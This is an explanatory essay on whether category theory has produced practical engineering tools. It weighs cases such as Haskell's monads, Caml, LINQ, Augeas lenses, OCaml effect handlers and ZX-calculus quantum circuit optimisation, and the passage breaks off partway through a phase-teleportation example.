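# Has category theory delivered practical engineering tools, and what does its record imply for AI safety research?

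## What category theory offers engineers, and how to tell whether it delivered

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that describes how things compose. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded it in the 1940s while connecting topology, the study of shapes, with algebra, and it has since become a common language of pure mathematics. Computer scientists also adopted it, and by the late 1980s some were recommending it to colleagues as a practical aid. Since about 2010, a community working under the name "applied category theory" has tried to extend it to engineering, epidemiology, chemistry and other fields where people assemble large systems from parts. Quanta Magazine's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place* (2026) reports that this community now has an annual conference, a journal, an institute and a research programme with British government funding, and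 adds that "skepticism abounds".

The dispute also matters for AI safety, where some researchers want to use category theory to define what an agent is or to explain what a trained neural network computes. The theory's record in older fields is some guide to whether they will succeed.

### Categories, functors and string diagrams

A category is a collection of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing arrows end to end. An arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C must compose to give an arrow from A to C, written g∘f. Composing a chain of three arrows must give the same result whichever neighbouring pair is composed first. Every object must also have an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. Otherwise, the objects and arrows can be almost anything. In a category of programs, the objects are data types and the arrows are computations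 that turn one type into another. derangedmathematician's *Is Category Theory Practical?* gives a chemical example, in which the objects are collections of molecules and the arrows are reactions.

A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition, and most of what category theorists promise engineers depends on this property. It means that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f), so translating a composite gives the same result as translating the pieces and composing the translations.

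In a monoidal category, one can compose things side by side, written ⊗, as well as one after another, written ∘. The two operations obey the law (g∘f)⊗(k∘h) = (g⊗k)∘(f⊗h). For example, if two production lines have two steps each, running the two complete lines side by side gives the same result as running both first steps together and then both second steps.

A string diagram is a drawing of boxes and wires that stands for a composite in a monoidal category. In a category of programs, the boxes are computations and the wires carry data. People had drawn such pictures for decades as informal aids. The mathematics adds a guarantee that the permitted ways of deforming the picture match the algebraic laws of monoidal categories exactly, as *Monoidal computer I* (2012) states in its introduction to the subject. Sliding a box along a wire is therefore a valid calculation, and a computer can do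 it too. The ZX-calculus, a graphical language for quantum circuits, works on this principle.

### A circuit computed part by part

Electrical circuits make a good example because engineers already draw them as boxes and wires. *A Compositional Framework for Passive Linear Networks* (Baez and Fong, 2015) builds a category in which each arrow is a circuit with marked input and output terminals. Composing two circuits means attaching the outputs of one to the inputs of the next. The paper also constructs a "black box functor", which sends each circuit to its external behaviour, the combinations of voltage and current that can occur at its terminals. For a resistor circuit with one input and one output, this behaviour is Ohm's law, V = RI, so a single number R describes it.

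Suppose a circuit has a 4-ohm resistor in series with a parallel pair of 6 and 3 ohms. Both resistors in the pair have the same voltage V across them, so they carry currents of V/6 and V/3. The total is V/2, the current that one 2-ohm resistor would carry. The same current I flows through the pair and the 4-ohm resistor, so the total voltage is 4I + 2I = 6I, and the whole circuit behaves as a 6-ohm resistor.

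One can also solve the whole circuit at once. With 12 volts across the circuit and a voltage of m at the junction, the current arriving at the junction, (12 − m)/4, must equal the current leaving it, m/6 + m/3. So m is 4 volts, the current is 2 amperes, and the resistance is 12/2, or 6 ohms, as before. Calling the map from circuits to behaviours a functor means that the two calculations agree for every circuit, however one divides it. This property, called compositionality, lets one compute the answer for the whole system from the answers for its parts.

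The general proof is harder than the arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, placing the 6-ohm and 3-ohm resistors side by side with ⊗ gives a circuit with two inputs and two outputs, and the ends must still be joined to put the resistors in parallel. Baez (2025), in *Double Categories of Open Systems*, sets out the extra operations this takes: joining two wires, splitting one, adding a loose one and capping one off. Under the black box functor, splitting a wire copies the voltage and divides the current, which gives the sum V/6 + V/3. Second, a plain wire ought to be the identity arrow, since attaching it changes nothing, but its resistance is zero, and Baez and Fong's first formulas, for the power a circuit consumes, divide by resistance. They avoided dividing by zero by mapping circuits to relations between voltages and currents, so that a plain wire becomes the relation "same voltage,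 same current".

The functor is designed to discard information. A 2-ohm resistor and two 1-ohm resistors in series have the same image, because no measurement at the terminals can distinguish them.

### The engineering promise

Advocates of category theory hope to do for models of epidemics, robots or power grids what the black box functor does for resistors. They promise three things.

The first is that models will be easy to combine. In *Applied Category Theory for Modeling*, Baez complains that a scientific model is too often monolithic code that only its makers understand, and that such models are hard to combine because nobody has spelled out their assumptions. In the categorical alternative, each model is an arrow with a declared interface. For example, separate teams could each model one species of plankton, then treat oxygen concentration as a single variable shared by all their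 models.

How well this works depends on what the interface includes. Two real resistors mounted close together warm each other and their resistances drift, so 4 + 2 is no longer quite 6. An interface that lists only voltage and current misses this because it leaves out heat. More generally, Baez, Cho and colleagues acknowledge in *Applied Category Theory in Chemistry, Computing, and Social Networks* that the method in its usual form does not capture behaviour that emerges only when systems combine. This gap matters to engineers because unexpected interactions between parts often cause problems.

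Advocates also promise to separate diagrams from their meaning, an approach they call functorial semantics. The diagram belongs to one category and its interpretation to another, and a functor maps the first to the second. Bradley (2018), in *What is Applied Category Theory?*, compares the diagram to grammar and the interpretation to what a sentence means. With this separation, a modeller can keep the diagram and change the functor. The modeller could then run the same disease model as a set of smooth equations or with random variation, and a colleague could question its assumptions without reading the code that solves it.

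The last part of the promise is that one piece of software can handle many kinds of model. *Computational category-theoretic rewriting* (2021) shows how this might work. A small category called a schema specifies a data structure. The schema for directed graphs has two objects, edges and vertices, and two arrows that assign each edge its source and its target. Other schemas specify other data structures, and a programmer can write an operation once for schemas in general and use it on all of them. The Topos Institute, a research centre in Berkeley, is building CatColab, a modelling environment that takes a similar approach to a range of modelling languages. In *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025), the institute described CatColab as still at an "early alpha stage". In *CatColab v0.4* (2026), it announced notebooks that users can compose.

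### The restatement objection

Electrical engineers could already calculate the 6 ohms without a functor. Baez and Fong acknowledge this, describing what they add to decades of circuit theory as "an emphasis on symplectic geometry and an explicitly compositional framework". Symplectic geometry is the mathematics of paired quantities such as position and momentum. They also did not expect to help practitioners soon, and predicted that ideas would at first flow from engineering into mathematics. Bradley quotes this prediction and extends it to the field as a whole.

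The standing objection to applied category theory is that many of its applications, like this one, restate known results in new words. The objection is old and comes from inside the field as much as from outside. Goguen (1989), in *A Categorical Manifesto*, urged computer scientists to use category theory but also named two ways to abuse it. "Specious generality" is a generalisation that brings in no new examples of interest. "Categorical overkill" is the use of categorical language where it isn't needed. John D. Cook, a consultant who has used category theory in software projects, writes in *Applied category theory* that many reported applications are "post hoc glosses". Laurens, in *What if category theory were a theory of everything*, cites Gioele Zardini, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a category theory enthusiast, as saying that no engineer will adopt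 a tool merely because a category describes the problem well; the description must also help solve it.

A correct description can also be useless. In the forum thread *ACT pedagogy and hype (cross post)* (Downes, 2024), Ryan Wisnesky, who turned categorical database theory into a commercial product, recalled the first time he ran one of the theory's basic operations. The software converted the records Alice, Bob and Charlie into 1, 2 and 3. This was mathematically correct, because the theory does not distinguish between two sets of three elements, but hopeless for anyone who wanted to keep the names. Wisnesky needed a postdoctoral position with the theory's author to work through the consequences.

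Advocates have a reasonable but partial answer to this objection. *How category theory is applied* (Cook, 2019) cites the philosopher Colin McLarty, for whom category theory makes hard problems stand out by clearing away a tangle of trivial ones, but does not solve the hard problems itself. Such restatement can be valuable, but if it is, it should lead to practical benefits, such as a program that took less time to write, a fault caught earlier, or a calculation that used to be out of reach. If no such benefit has appeared after some years, the objection stands.

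### Four tests and three roles

Four tests make the disagreement easier to settle in particular cases.

A working tool is software that people other than its authors use for their own purposes. For example, the Topos Institute intends CatColab both to serve modellers in science and engineering and to validate the institute's new mathematics, but only the first kind of use would count.

A verification gain means being able to check a system faster, at larger scale, or with a stronger guarantee than earlier methods allowed. This test is narrow but hard to fake, because someone else can usually repeat the check.

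A new result is a theorem, design or finding that nobody had before in the field of application, so new theorems in category theory do not count. Even advocates claim little here. Baez reports that chemists might have hoped for theorems about open Petri nets with rates, a kind of diagram for chemical reactions, but that nobody has yet proved any about their dynamics, partly because few have tried. So far, these nets have mainly been used in epidemiology software. A reader who commented on Cook (2026), *The mythology of category theory*, had looked for anything on the level of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, and found nothing.

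The counterfactual test is whether the same result was, or could easily have been, reached without category theory. It is the most important of the four tests and the hardest to apply. derangedmathematician imagines a theory with a corollary that makes cold fusion possible. The theory seems to deserve no credit if one can derive the corollary by much simpler means, but a lot if nobody would have thought of it otherwise. In practice, the best evidence is independent discovery. Baez and colleagues point out that people keep rediscovering lenses, a structure for systems that pass information in both directions, in logic, databases, machine learning and game theory. They reasonably take this as a sign of how useful lenses are. But Kurt Gödel had an early version in his work on arithmetic, and Valeria de Paiva put it into categorical form only later, so people can find the structure without category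 theory.

Much also depends on the role the mathematics plays. It may run inside the tool, as in SageMath, an open-source computer algebra system that records which categories each object belongs to and uses that information to construct new maps. Given the map that sends whole numbers to their remainders modulo 2, SageMath can construct the corresponding map between matrices automatically. Category theory may instead guide a tool's design but not appear in the finished product. Erik Meijer told Cook that categorical thinking guided the design of LINQ, which lets programmers write database queries inside ordinary code, and a programmer can use LINQ for years without encountering a category. Monads, a categorical pattern for chaining computations, also belong partly in this group. Or someone may use category theory to describe something that already exists, as Baez and Fong did with circuits.

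A description after the fact fails the counterfactual test by definition, though it may lead to something later. Mathematics inside a tool is the easiest case to examine, because one can sometimes remove it and see what happens. Guidance may be the most valuable contribution, but it is hard to examine because it leaves no trace in the product and the evidence is usually the designer's own memory.

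### What each kind of evidence can show

Deployment is strong evidence that software works, because people who depend on it for their jobs have reason to drop it if it fails. But their continued use is little evidence that category theory helped. They may value the software for its speed, price or documentation, and a competitor built without category theory might do as well.

Benchmarks run several tools on the same tasks, so anyone can see which was faster or more accurate and by how much. They are weaker evidence when the new tool's developers choose the tasks and the competing tools, as they often do. A better score may also come entirely from careful programming rather than from the categorical idea.

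Only a controlled test deals with that last problem directly. The experimenter changes the categorical component, keeps everything else fixed and measures the difference. This gives the best evidence about causes, but it tends to come from small problems, and the effect may shrink or vanish on industrial ones.

Case reports come from real projects, with deadlines and untidy data. They can show that a method is feasible and, if the authors are candid, how much work it took. In the thread that Downes started, Baez wrote that he needed ten years, and the help of epidemiologists who also knew computer science, before he could help people create useful software with category theory. But a case report rarely has a comparison group, and its author is usually the person who proposed the method. If the project went well, the reader cannot know whether a competent team with ordinary tools would have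 done as well.

Publication data show where researchers direct their attention. *Mapping Category Theory* (2026) examined 33,947 publications on category theory from 1942 to 2024 and counted which other subject codes appeared with them. Theoretical computer science was the main applied field linked to category theory. The code for theory of software appeared with topics in category theory 774 times, compared with 2,269 times for a single pair of codes within algebra. These counts help trace when a field grew and in which direction. They provide almost no evidence of use, because a paper on the theory of software doesn't show that anyone built or used a tool, and engineers who adopt a tool rarely write for mathematics journals.

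All five kinds of evidence are biased because people write up their successes more often than their failures. We don't know how large this bias is in category theory, but there are signs of it. Downes quotes a critic, Patrick Nicodemus, who was unconvinced by many of the field's claims but mostly kept quiet because constantly criticizing colleagues did not seem collegial. Post-mortems are also rare. One exception is *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017), which discusses Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who began using category theory in the 1950s. It concludes that the category theory was among the most important obstacles to the acceptance of his ideas.

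Some successes also go uncounted. Genovese and Hedges (2020), two researchers in the field, agreed in a forum discussion that reviewers for its main conference seemed to penalize papers for including code. Moeller (2026) describes applied category theory as a community more than a topic, and has the impression, but gives no figures, that quantum computing researchers now attend its conference less. If that is right, some of the most practical work is no longer being labeled applied category theory, and a count of results by that label will miss it.

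## Deployed software: programming languages and configuration tools

Category theory has probably reached more people through programming languages than through anything labeled "applied category theory". Monads, the Categorical Abstract Machine, LINQ, lenses and algebraic effects all began in theoretical papers and ended up in software that people use without knowing the theory. Each used the mathematics differently, and in several cases programmers had other ways to get the same result.

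### Monads and Haskell's input and output

A committee of academics began designing Haskell in the late 1980s. The language is pure, meaning that a function's result depends only on its arguments and evaluating the function has no side effects, such as printing a line or changing a stored value. Purity makes programs easier to reason about, but a program must still read files and print results. In *A History of Haskell*, Simon Peyton Jones recalls that the designers most feared that people would see Haskell as a toy because it handled input and output badly.

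The first version of the language treated a program as a function from a list of the operating system's responses to a list of requests. Programmers could also give each operation two functions, one to run on success and one to run on failure. Both methods worked but were clumsy. In the two-function style, the type of the file-reading operation listed both functions and didn't show that the result was text.

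A better method came from the theorist Eugenio Moggi, who was working on a different problem. In *Computational Lambda-Calculus and Monads* (1988), Moggi wanted a correct way to prove that two programs are equivalent. The usual method treated programs as terms of the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, and Moggi considered this a gross simplification. His calculus distinguishes a value of type A from a computation of type TA, which yields such a value. A program that takes an A and yields a B is then an arrow from A to TB. Composing two such arrows requires extra structure on T, and category theorists already called a T with that structure a monad.

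In Haskell, a monad comes with two functions. The first, `return`, turns a value into a computation that does nothing except yield it. The second, written `>>=` and pronounced "bind", runs a computation and passes its result to a function that supplies the next computation. The monad laws require that `return` change nothing at either end of a chain and that the grouping of a chain not matter. In other words, the arrows from A to TB must themselves form a category, with `return` as the identity. The monad for values that may be missing is short enough to give in full:

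```haskell
data Maybe a = Nothing | Just a

return x = Just x
Nothing >>= next = Nothing
Just x  >>= next = next x

bossPhone name = lookup name bosses >>= \boss -> lookup boss phones
```

Here `lookup` searches a table and returns `Nothing` if the entry is missing. If the first search returns `Nothing`, bind skips the second, so the programmer doesn't have to write a check. If the phone numbers are stored as text, the result has type `Maybe String`, and the compiler rejects code that passes it to a function expecting a plain `String`. In many other languages, forgetting to check for a missing value crashes the running program.

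Input and output work in the same way:

```haskell
readFile   :: FilePath -> IO String
countWords :: String -> Int

main = readFile "notes.txt" >>= \text -> print (countWords text)
```

In Haskell, the expression `countWords (readFile "notes.txt")` doesn't compile, because `readFile` returns a computation and `countWords` needs text. A reader can also see from the type of `countWords`, `String -> Int`, that the function sends no messages and changes no files. If a colleague later makes it write to a log, its type must become `String -> IO Int`, and the compiler will flag every place that used the old version. Programmers can bypass this guarantee with `unsafePerformIO`, a function whose name Haskell's designers chose to discourage its use.

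Philip Wadler turned Moggi's semantics into a programming technique. He saw that a mathematical semantics is much like an interpreter written in a functional language, so the same structure could organise ordinary programs. In *The essence of functional programming*, he modified a simple interpreter to support error messages, state, output and non-deterministic choice, and told readers they needed no category theory to follow. The Glasgow Haskell Compiler offered monadic input and output in its first full release, in December 1992, and the language standard adopted it in 1996. According to Peyton Jones, it soon displaced the older methods. Haskell still had few users when he and his colleagues wrote their history of the language, which describes them as a "smallish, and rather geeky" group.

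The design later helped Peyton Jones and three colleagues find two new operators for combining memory transactions. Transactional memory lets a program run a group of memory operations as a unit, and undo and retry them if another thread interferes. The system must log every read and write that it may have to undo. In Haskell, most memory operations belong to pure code and need no log. Researchers had studied transactional memory in conventional languages for ten years, but Peyton Jones and his colleagues found the operators immediately when they moved it to Haskell.

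The counterfactual test gives a mixed result. Haskell had input and output before it had monads, and the language Clean solved the same problem with types that guarantee a program holds only one copy of the state of the outside world. Haskell's designers also noticed that a small change of syntax made programs in the two-function style look very much like monadic ones. They wondered whether the special notation that made monads readable could have saved the older methods. The protection against missing values comes from the type `Maybe`, not from bind, and Rust provides it without a general concept of a monad. Moggi's work added one interface for many kinds of effect, so that a programmer can write a library function once and use it with any monad. That interface would have been harder to find by accident. However, the compiler doesn't check the monad laws, and some Haskell programmers use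 the interface where the laws fail.

### The Categorical Abstract Machine

Early versions of the Caml programming language used category theory in their implementation, but the developers later removed it. The theory came in through the Categorical Abstract Machine. An abstract machine is an imaginary processor with a small set of instructions, which a compiler can target instead of real hardware. Lecture slides from FUN MOOC, a French online course platform, date the design to 1985 and credit Guy Cousineau, Pierre-Louis Curien and Michel Mauny. The design drew on Curien's method of translating functional programs into arrows of a category, and its instructions were the operations that build those arrows, such as composition and pairing. Ascánder Suárez released the first implementation of Caml, short for Categorical Abstract Machine Language, in 1987. According to the OCaml project's history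 of the language, the system became popular although it was slow, and earned the nickname "Heavy Caml".

In *The ZINC experiment* (1990), Xavier Leroy explained why he wanted a replacement for Caml. Caml needed at least five megabytes of memory for a decent response time, too much for the microcomputers on which students might have learned it. Anyone who wanted to understand how it worked had to read 70,000 lines of sparsely commented code.

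The machine itself caused part of the slowness. Caml programmers usually write a function of several arguments as a chain of one-argument functions, where supplying the first argument returns a function that takes the second, and so on. Leroy shows in *From Krivine's machine to the Caml implementations* that the Categorical Abstract Machine followed this definition literally. For a call with n arguments, it needlessly built n − 1 temporary functions in memory and made n − 1 calls that returned immediately.

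Leroy's new machine put all the arguments on a stack and jumped straight to the function's code, as the languages Forth and PostScript already did. This and a better way of storing variables typically cut memory allocation and the time spent reclaiming memory by a factor of four. The new system, Caml Light, interpreted its instructions one by one but still outperformed the old system, which compiled programs to machine code. Its successor, OCaml, is used in finance, compiler construction and program analysis, and none of these uses depend on the categorical machine.

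Caml also did not need category theory to get started. Leroy groups Caml's abstract machine with the 1960s SECD machine and the Functional Abstract Machine, which Luca Cardelli used for a fast implementation of a related language in Edinburgh. He describes the differences between them as "inessential variations in presentation, categorical folklore". He gives abstract machines in general more credit, saying that developers could have reached a fast compiler more directly without them, but that perhaps nobody would have tried.

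### LINQ and the duality of SQL and NoSQL

LINQ was a commercial product from the start, and its users are C# and Visual Basic programmers. Erik Meijer's *Confessions Of A Used Programming Language Salesman* traces it to his attempts to spare business programmers from juggling database tables, objects and XML documents. He first helped to build HaskellDB, a library that uses a monad to build a description of a query and then translates it into SQL, the standard database language. After joining Microsoft, he worked on the research language Cω and then on LINQ, which Meijer, Beckman and Bierman (2006) presented in *LINQ* as a pattern of standard query operators for all three forms of data.

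The central operator, SelectMany, is bind for lists. It takes a list and a function that returns a list, applies the function to each element, and joins the resulting lists into one. Given a list of customers and a function that returns a customer's orders, it produces a single list of all their orders.

In *Monads, part twelve*, Meijer's colleague Eric Lippert (2013) recalls that the prerelease version of LINQ translated queries directly into nested binds. When programmers nested queries eight or nine deep, the compiler hung and ran out of memory. Each level multiplied the number of interpretations the compiler had to consider, and Lippert showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known. The team scrapped the translation and wrote a special version of SelectMany, along with a more complicated scheme for long queries.

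The released LINQ is therefore only loosely monadic. Meijer regrets that the type system of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, cannot enforce the monad pattern. Lippert shows that LINQ's syntax also works for values that may be missing, but says the team designed it to be comfortable only for the sequence monad. The blog post *Beyond the Monad fashion (I.)* likewise says that programmers in practice use the syntax for collections.

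Other languages offered similar conveniences without monads. Python, for instance, has had a compact notation for filtering and combining lists since 2000. LINQ can also send the same query to a remote database, but this feature doesn't come from monads. The compiler passes the query as data to a library, which translates it into SQL. Meijer compares this to quotation in Lisp, a language from the 1950s. The idea that a handful of operators would be enough for tables, objects and XML alike does seem to have come from category theory.

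In 2011, Meijer and Gavin Bierman made a bolder claim about NoSQL databases, which store data without the tables of the relational model. Slashdot's *SQL and NoSQL are Two Sides of the Same Coin* summarised their argument as a proof that the two models are mathematically dual, accompanied by a monadic query language for what they called "coSQL". In category theory, reversing all of a structure's arrows gives its dual. In a relational database, each order contains the key of the customer who placed it, so the order points to the customer, whereas in a key-value store the customer's record points to the orders.

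Edgar Codd's relational algebra gave SQL a formal basis and helped to create a billion-dollar industry. Computerwoche's *Microsoft researchers* quotes the coSQL researchers as expecting their formalisation to "allow the same economic growth to occur" for key-value stores. The stores did grow, but without a coSQL standard, and leading products such as MongoDB and Cassandra kept their own query languages. Database designers had also long known that pointers could go in either direction, since hierarchical databases of the 1960s pointed from parent to child. The duality is a neat description, but it doesn't seem to have changed what anyone built.

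### Lenses, from view updates to Augeas

Suppose someone edits a summary of some data. How should the original data change to match? Database researchers call this the view-update problem. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues, in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, addressed it for tree-shaped data with a small programming language in which every program runs in both directions. They called each program a lens. It has a function get, which takes the original c to a view a, and a function put, which takes an edited view and the old original to a new original. Two laws connect them:

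- GetPut: put(get(c), c) = c
- PutGet: get(put(a, c)) = a

Consider one line of a file that lists the computers on a network:

```
192.168.0.7    printer    # second floor
```

Let get return the address and the name, ignoring the spaces and the comment. If an administrator changes the name to `scanner`, put should insert the new name into the old line and leave everything else alone:

```
192.168.0.7    scanner    # second floor
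```

A put that reduced each run of spaces to one would satisfy PutGet, because reading the file back would still give the right name. But it would break GetPut, because saving without a change would alter the file. A put that always returned the old line would satisfy GetPut but break PutGet, because the edit would be lost. The laws don't require get and put to be inverses, which would be impossible here because many lines that differ only in their spacing have the same view.

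The laws also limit which edits a lens can accept. If the administrator typed `scanner # old` as the name, get would treat everything after the `#` as a comment and return only `scanner`, which breaks PutGet. A lens's definition must therefore specify which views are legal. With that information, a programmer can build a large lens from small ones, and a type checker can confirm that the combination still obeys the laws.

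Foster and several colleagues applied the idea to text with a language called Boomerang, and David Lutterkort, an engineer at Red Hat, applied it to system administration. Linux stores its settings in text files with many different formats, and administrators traditionally edit them with scripts. In *AUGEAS*, Lutterkort (2008) explains why these scripts go wrong even in simple formats. In one popular format, `#` starts a comment, so a script might delete everything after it. That damages quoted text containing the character, and a script that allows for quotation marks will still damage a setting such as `V=x#y`. Existing tools also duplicated each other's work. Webmin could edit many kinds of file, but its code was in Perl, so it was no help to Puppet, a configuration manager written in Ruby.

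Lutterkort's program, Augeas, uses lenses to present each file as a tree and to write the edited tree back with comments and spacing intact. Its type checker enforces the laws' restrictions on how lenses can be combined. Lutterkort limited the file descriptions to regular expressions in the strict mathematical sense because some of the necessary checks are uncomputable for richer languages.

Augeas is a working tool. Puppet added support for it, and a columnist in ;login:, the magazine of the USENIX computing association, recommended it after years of writing a separate script for each file format, despite disliking the word "lens". The lens laws matter directly to these users, who expect a small edit to leave the rest of a file unchanged.

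It is much less clear that category theory deserves the credit. Foster and colleagues took their problem from databases and their method from programming languages. Frank Oles had used a very similar structure in a categorical account of program variables in 1982, but a database researcher could have written both laws without knowing any category theory.

### Algebraic effects in OCaml

Monads don't compose well. A programmer who has one monad for stored state and another for errors must still decide how to merge them, for instance whether an error should undo earlier changes to the state. In the early 2000s Gordon Plotkin and John Power proposed describing effects by the operations that cause them and the equations between those operations. For a single stored number, the operations are reading and writing. One equation makes writing 3 and then 5 equivalent to writing 5, and another makes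 reading just after writing 5 give 5. They showed that these operations and equations determine the monad. One can then combine effects by merging their operations and equations and adding any equations that relate the effects.

Raising an error fits this scheme, but recovering from one doesn't. Plotkin and Matija Pretnar explained recovery in *Handlers of Algebraic Effects* (2009). In their account, a program requests an operation, and a separate handler determines what the request means. When a program requests the temperature, for example, the language pauses it and passes the handler both the request and the rest of the computation. In normal use, the handler reads a sensor and resumes the program with the result. In a test, another handler can resume the same program with 20 degrees. This is close to functorial semantics, with the program as the diagram and the handler as its meaning.

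Pretnar and Andrej Bauer built an experimental language, Eff, around handlers. OCaml was the first widely used language to adopt them, three decades after Caml had abandoned its categorical machine. The OCaml project lists effect handlers among the main additions in version 5.0, which it released in 2022 after rewriting the software that runs OCaml programs. So far, the main direct users of handlers are developers of concurrency libraries such as Eio, who use them to pause one task and resume another.

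OCaml leaves out much of the theory. It checks no equations, and its types don't show which effects a function may request, so a request without a handler causes a runtime error. The underlying mechanism, delimited continuations, came from research on Scheme and related languages in the late 1980s. Go and Java can also pause and resume large numbers of tasks, using lightweight threads built into the language. The algebra guided OCaml's designers to a tidy interface that library authors can extend, and this interface is the part that would be hardest to credit to another source.

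### The evidence on defects

A type checker rules out particular mistakes, but that doesn't prove that people who use type-checked languages produce fewer defects overall. The best-known attempt to find out ended in a dispute.

In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (2014), Baishakhi Ray and three colleagues examined 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained words such as "error" or "fix". After adjusting for factors such as the size and age of each project, they found somewhat fewer bug fixes in functional languages. They cautioned that the effect of language was modest, and that project size, team size and the size of each change mattered far more.

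Emery Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019. They could repeat only part of the original study, because some of the code was missing and some files were in the wrong language category. Many files that the study had counted as TypeScript were translations of menus and messages. After they cleaned the data and corrected the statistics, the number of languages with a significant link to defects fell from eleven to four, and the remaining effects were very small. Ray's team replied that the reanalysis had largely reproduced their results, and that both sides agreed the effects were small and might not exist.

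Even the original figures would have been weak evidence for category theory. Haskell and Scala did better than average, but so did Clojure, a functional language without static types, and Ruby, which is neither functional nor statically typed. Languages also attract different programmers and kinds of project, and adjusting for size can't fully remove those differences.

Experiments avoid that problem, but they have tested static types in general. Stefan Hanenberg had 49 students write a small program, some with static types and some without, in a language he had designed for the purpose. He reported in 2010 that the types gave no overall advantage. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr took 400 known bugs from public JavaScript projects, restored the code to its state before each repair, and added type annotations. The checkers Flow and TypeScript each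 caught 15 per cent of the bugs. This is a useful gain, since the bugs had survived the developers' own testing, but neither checker depends on monads or tracks side effects. Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment on Haskell, comparing programmers who work with and without its separation of pure functions from input and output.

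## Benchmarks in quantum circuit compilation

Quantum compilers are easier to compare fairly than programming languages, whose users differ as well. A tester can give two compilers the same circuit and count the resource-intensive operations left in each result. In 2019, a method based on string diagrams matched or beat the best published counts on most circuits in a standard set. Days later, two other researchers reported nearly identical counts without using the diagrams.

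### From categorical quantum mechanics to the ZX-calculus

Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke founded categorical quantum mechanics in 2004 by treating quantum processes as arrows in a monoidal category whose objects are quantum systems. Their string diagrams also allow a wire to bend. A wire bent into a U stands for a pair of entangled particles, and an upside-down U stands for a measurement that finds two particles in that same entangled state.

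Quantum teleportation transfers the state of one particle to a distant one, using an entangled pair and two ordinary bits. In the diagrams, this is a wire with two bends, and pulling the wire straight shows that the state arrives intact. If the measurement has an outcome that alters the state, the two bits tell the receiver how to correct it. Physicists had known the protocol since 1993, so the diagram restated a known result, but it was much shorter than the usual matrix algebra. Coecke later used similar diagrams for sentences in work on quantum language processing.

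Coecke and Ross Duncan adapted the diagrams to circuits in the ZX-calculus, which *A Review on Quantum Circuit Optimization using ZX-Calculus* (Fischbach, Talbot and Bouvry, 2025) dates to 2008. The calculus describes qubits, the quantum version of bits. A qubit has a state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers, and |a|² and |b|² are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. A phase gate multiplies b by e^(iα), which rotates b by an angle α without changing either probability. The Hadamard gate, H, turns |0⟩ into |+⟩, an equal combination of |0⟩ and |1⟩, and |1⟩ into |−⟩, the same combination with a minus sign on |1⟩.

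ZX-diagrams consist of wires and dots, and researchers call the dots spiders because they can have any number of legs. A Z-spider with phase α stands for the operation

|0…0⟩⟨0…0| + e^(iα) |1…1⟩⟨1…1|

A Z-spider with phase α takes all-0 inputs to all-0 outputs, takes all-1 inputs to all-1 outputs multiplied by e^(iα), and removes the rest of the state. With one wire in and one out, it is a phase gate. With one wire in, two out and no phase, it copies the basis states, so it turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. An X-spider does the same with |+⟩ and |−⟩ in place of |0⟩ and |1⟩. The CNOT gate, which flips a target qubit if a control qubit is 1, is a Z-spider on the control's wire joined to an X-spider on the target's wire.

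A few rules do most of the work:

- Fusion: two spiders of the same type joined by a plain wire merge into one, and their phases add.
- Colour change: an X-spider equals a Z-spider with an H on every leg, and the other way round. The name comes from the convention of drawing Z-spiders green and X-spiders red.
- Removal: two H gates in a row equal a plain wire, and so does a two-legged spider with no phase.

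Other rules cover how Z-spiders and X-spiders interact. Only the connections matter, so a computer can store a diagram as a graph with a phase at each vertex, and a programmer can write the rewriting code without knowing any category theory.

The map from diagrams to the operations they describe is a functor, an example of functorial semantics. The rules are sound, meaning they never change the operation. A set of rules is complete if it can turn any diagram into any other that describes the same operation. Miriam Backens proved completeness in 2014 for diagrams whose phases are multiples of π/2, and others later found complete rules for multiples of π/4 and then for all angles. With complete rules, one never needs matrices, which have 2⁵⁰ rows for 50 qubits, to show that two diagrams are equivalent. But completeness doesn't guarantee that the derivation is short or that a computer can find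 it.

### Why compilers count T gates

A phase of π/4 gives the T gate and a phase of π/2 gives the S gate, so two T gates in a row make an S. H, S and CNOT generate the Clifford gates, which do not include T. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains only Clifford gates, so a quantum computer limited to them would have no advantage. Adding T makes it possible to approximate any quantum computation.

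Unfortunately, the T gate is also the one that needs the most hardware and time. Quantum hardware makes frequent errors, which error correction handles by spreading each logical qubit over many physical ones. In the surface code, a leading error-correction scheme, Clifford gates are fairly easy to perform on logical qubits. T gates usually require preparing many noisy copies of a special "magic state", distilling them into a few good ones, and using up one good copy per gate. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a T gate's resource use, measured in qubits multiplied by time, is about a hundred times that of a CNOT between neighbouring qubits.

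Compiler researchers therefore compare T-counts, the number of T gates left after optimisation. This measure is cruder than it was in 2019, because magic state cultivation, which Craig Gidney and two colleagues proposed in 2024, brings the resources needed for a T gate much closer to those needed for a CNOT. A compiler that removes T gates by adding many CNOTs may therefore no longer reduce the total resources a circuit needs.

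### Phase teleportation

The 2019 method comes from Kissinger and van de Wetering (2020), in *Reducing T-count with the ZX-calculus*, the published version of a preprint from the year before. Consider one qubit that goes through these gates, where a second qubit controls the CNOT:

```
before:   T   H   CNOT target   H   T
after:    S   H   CNOT target   H
```

A compiler that merges only neighbouring phase gates would leave both T gates in place, because a T gate doesn't commute with an H gate. Phase teleportation removes them as follows.

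1. Replace the two phases with variables α₁ and α₂, and record in a table that each equals π/4.
2. Draw the circuit as a ZX-diagram. Along the qubit's wire come a Z-spider with phase α₁, an H, an X-spider joined to the control qubit, another H, and a Z-spider with phase α₂.
3. Apply the colour change rule to the X-spider. It becomes a Z-spider with an H on each of its three legs. Two of these cancel the H gates already on the wire, and the third stays on the link to the control qubit.
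4. Three Z-spiders now sit in a row with only plain wire between them. Fuse them into one spider with phase α₁ + α₂.
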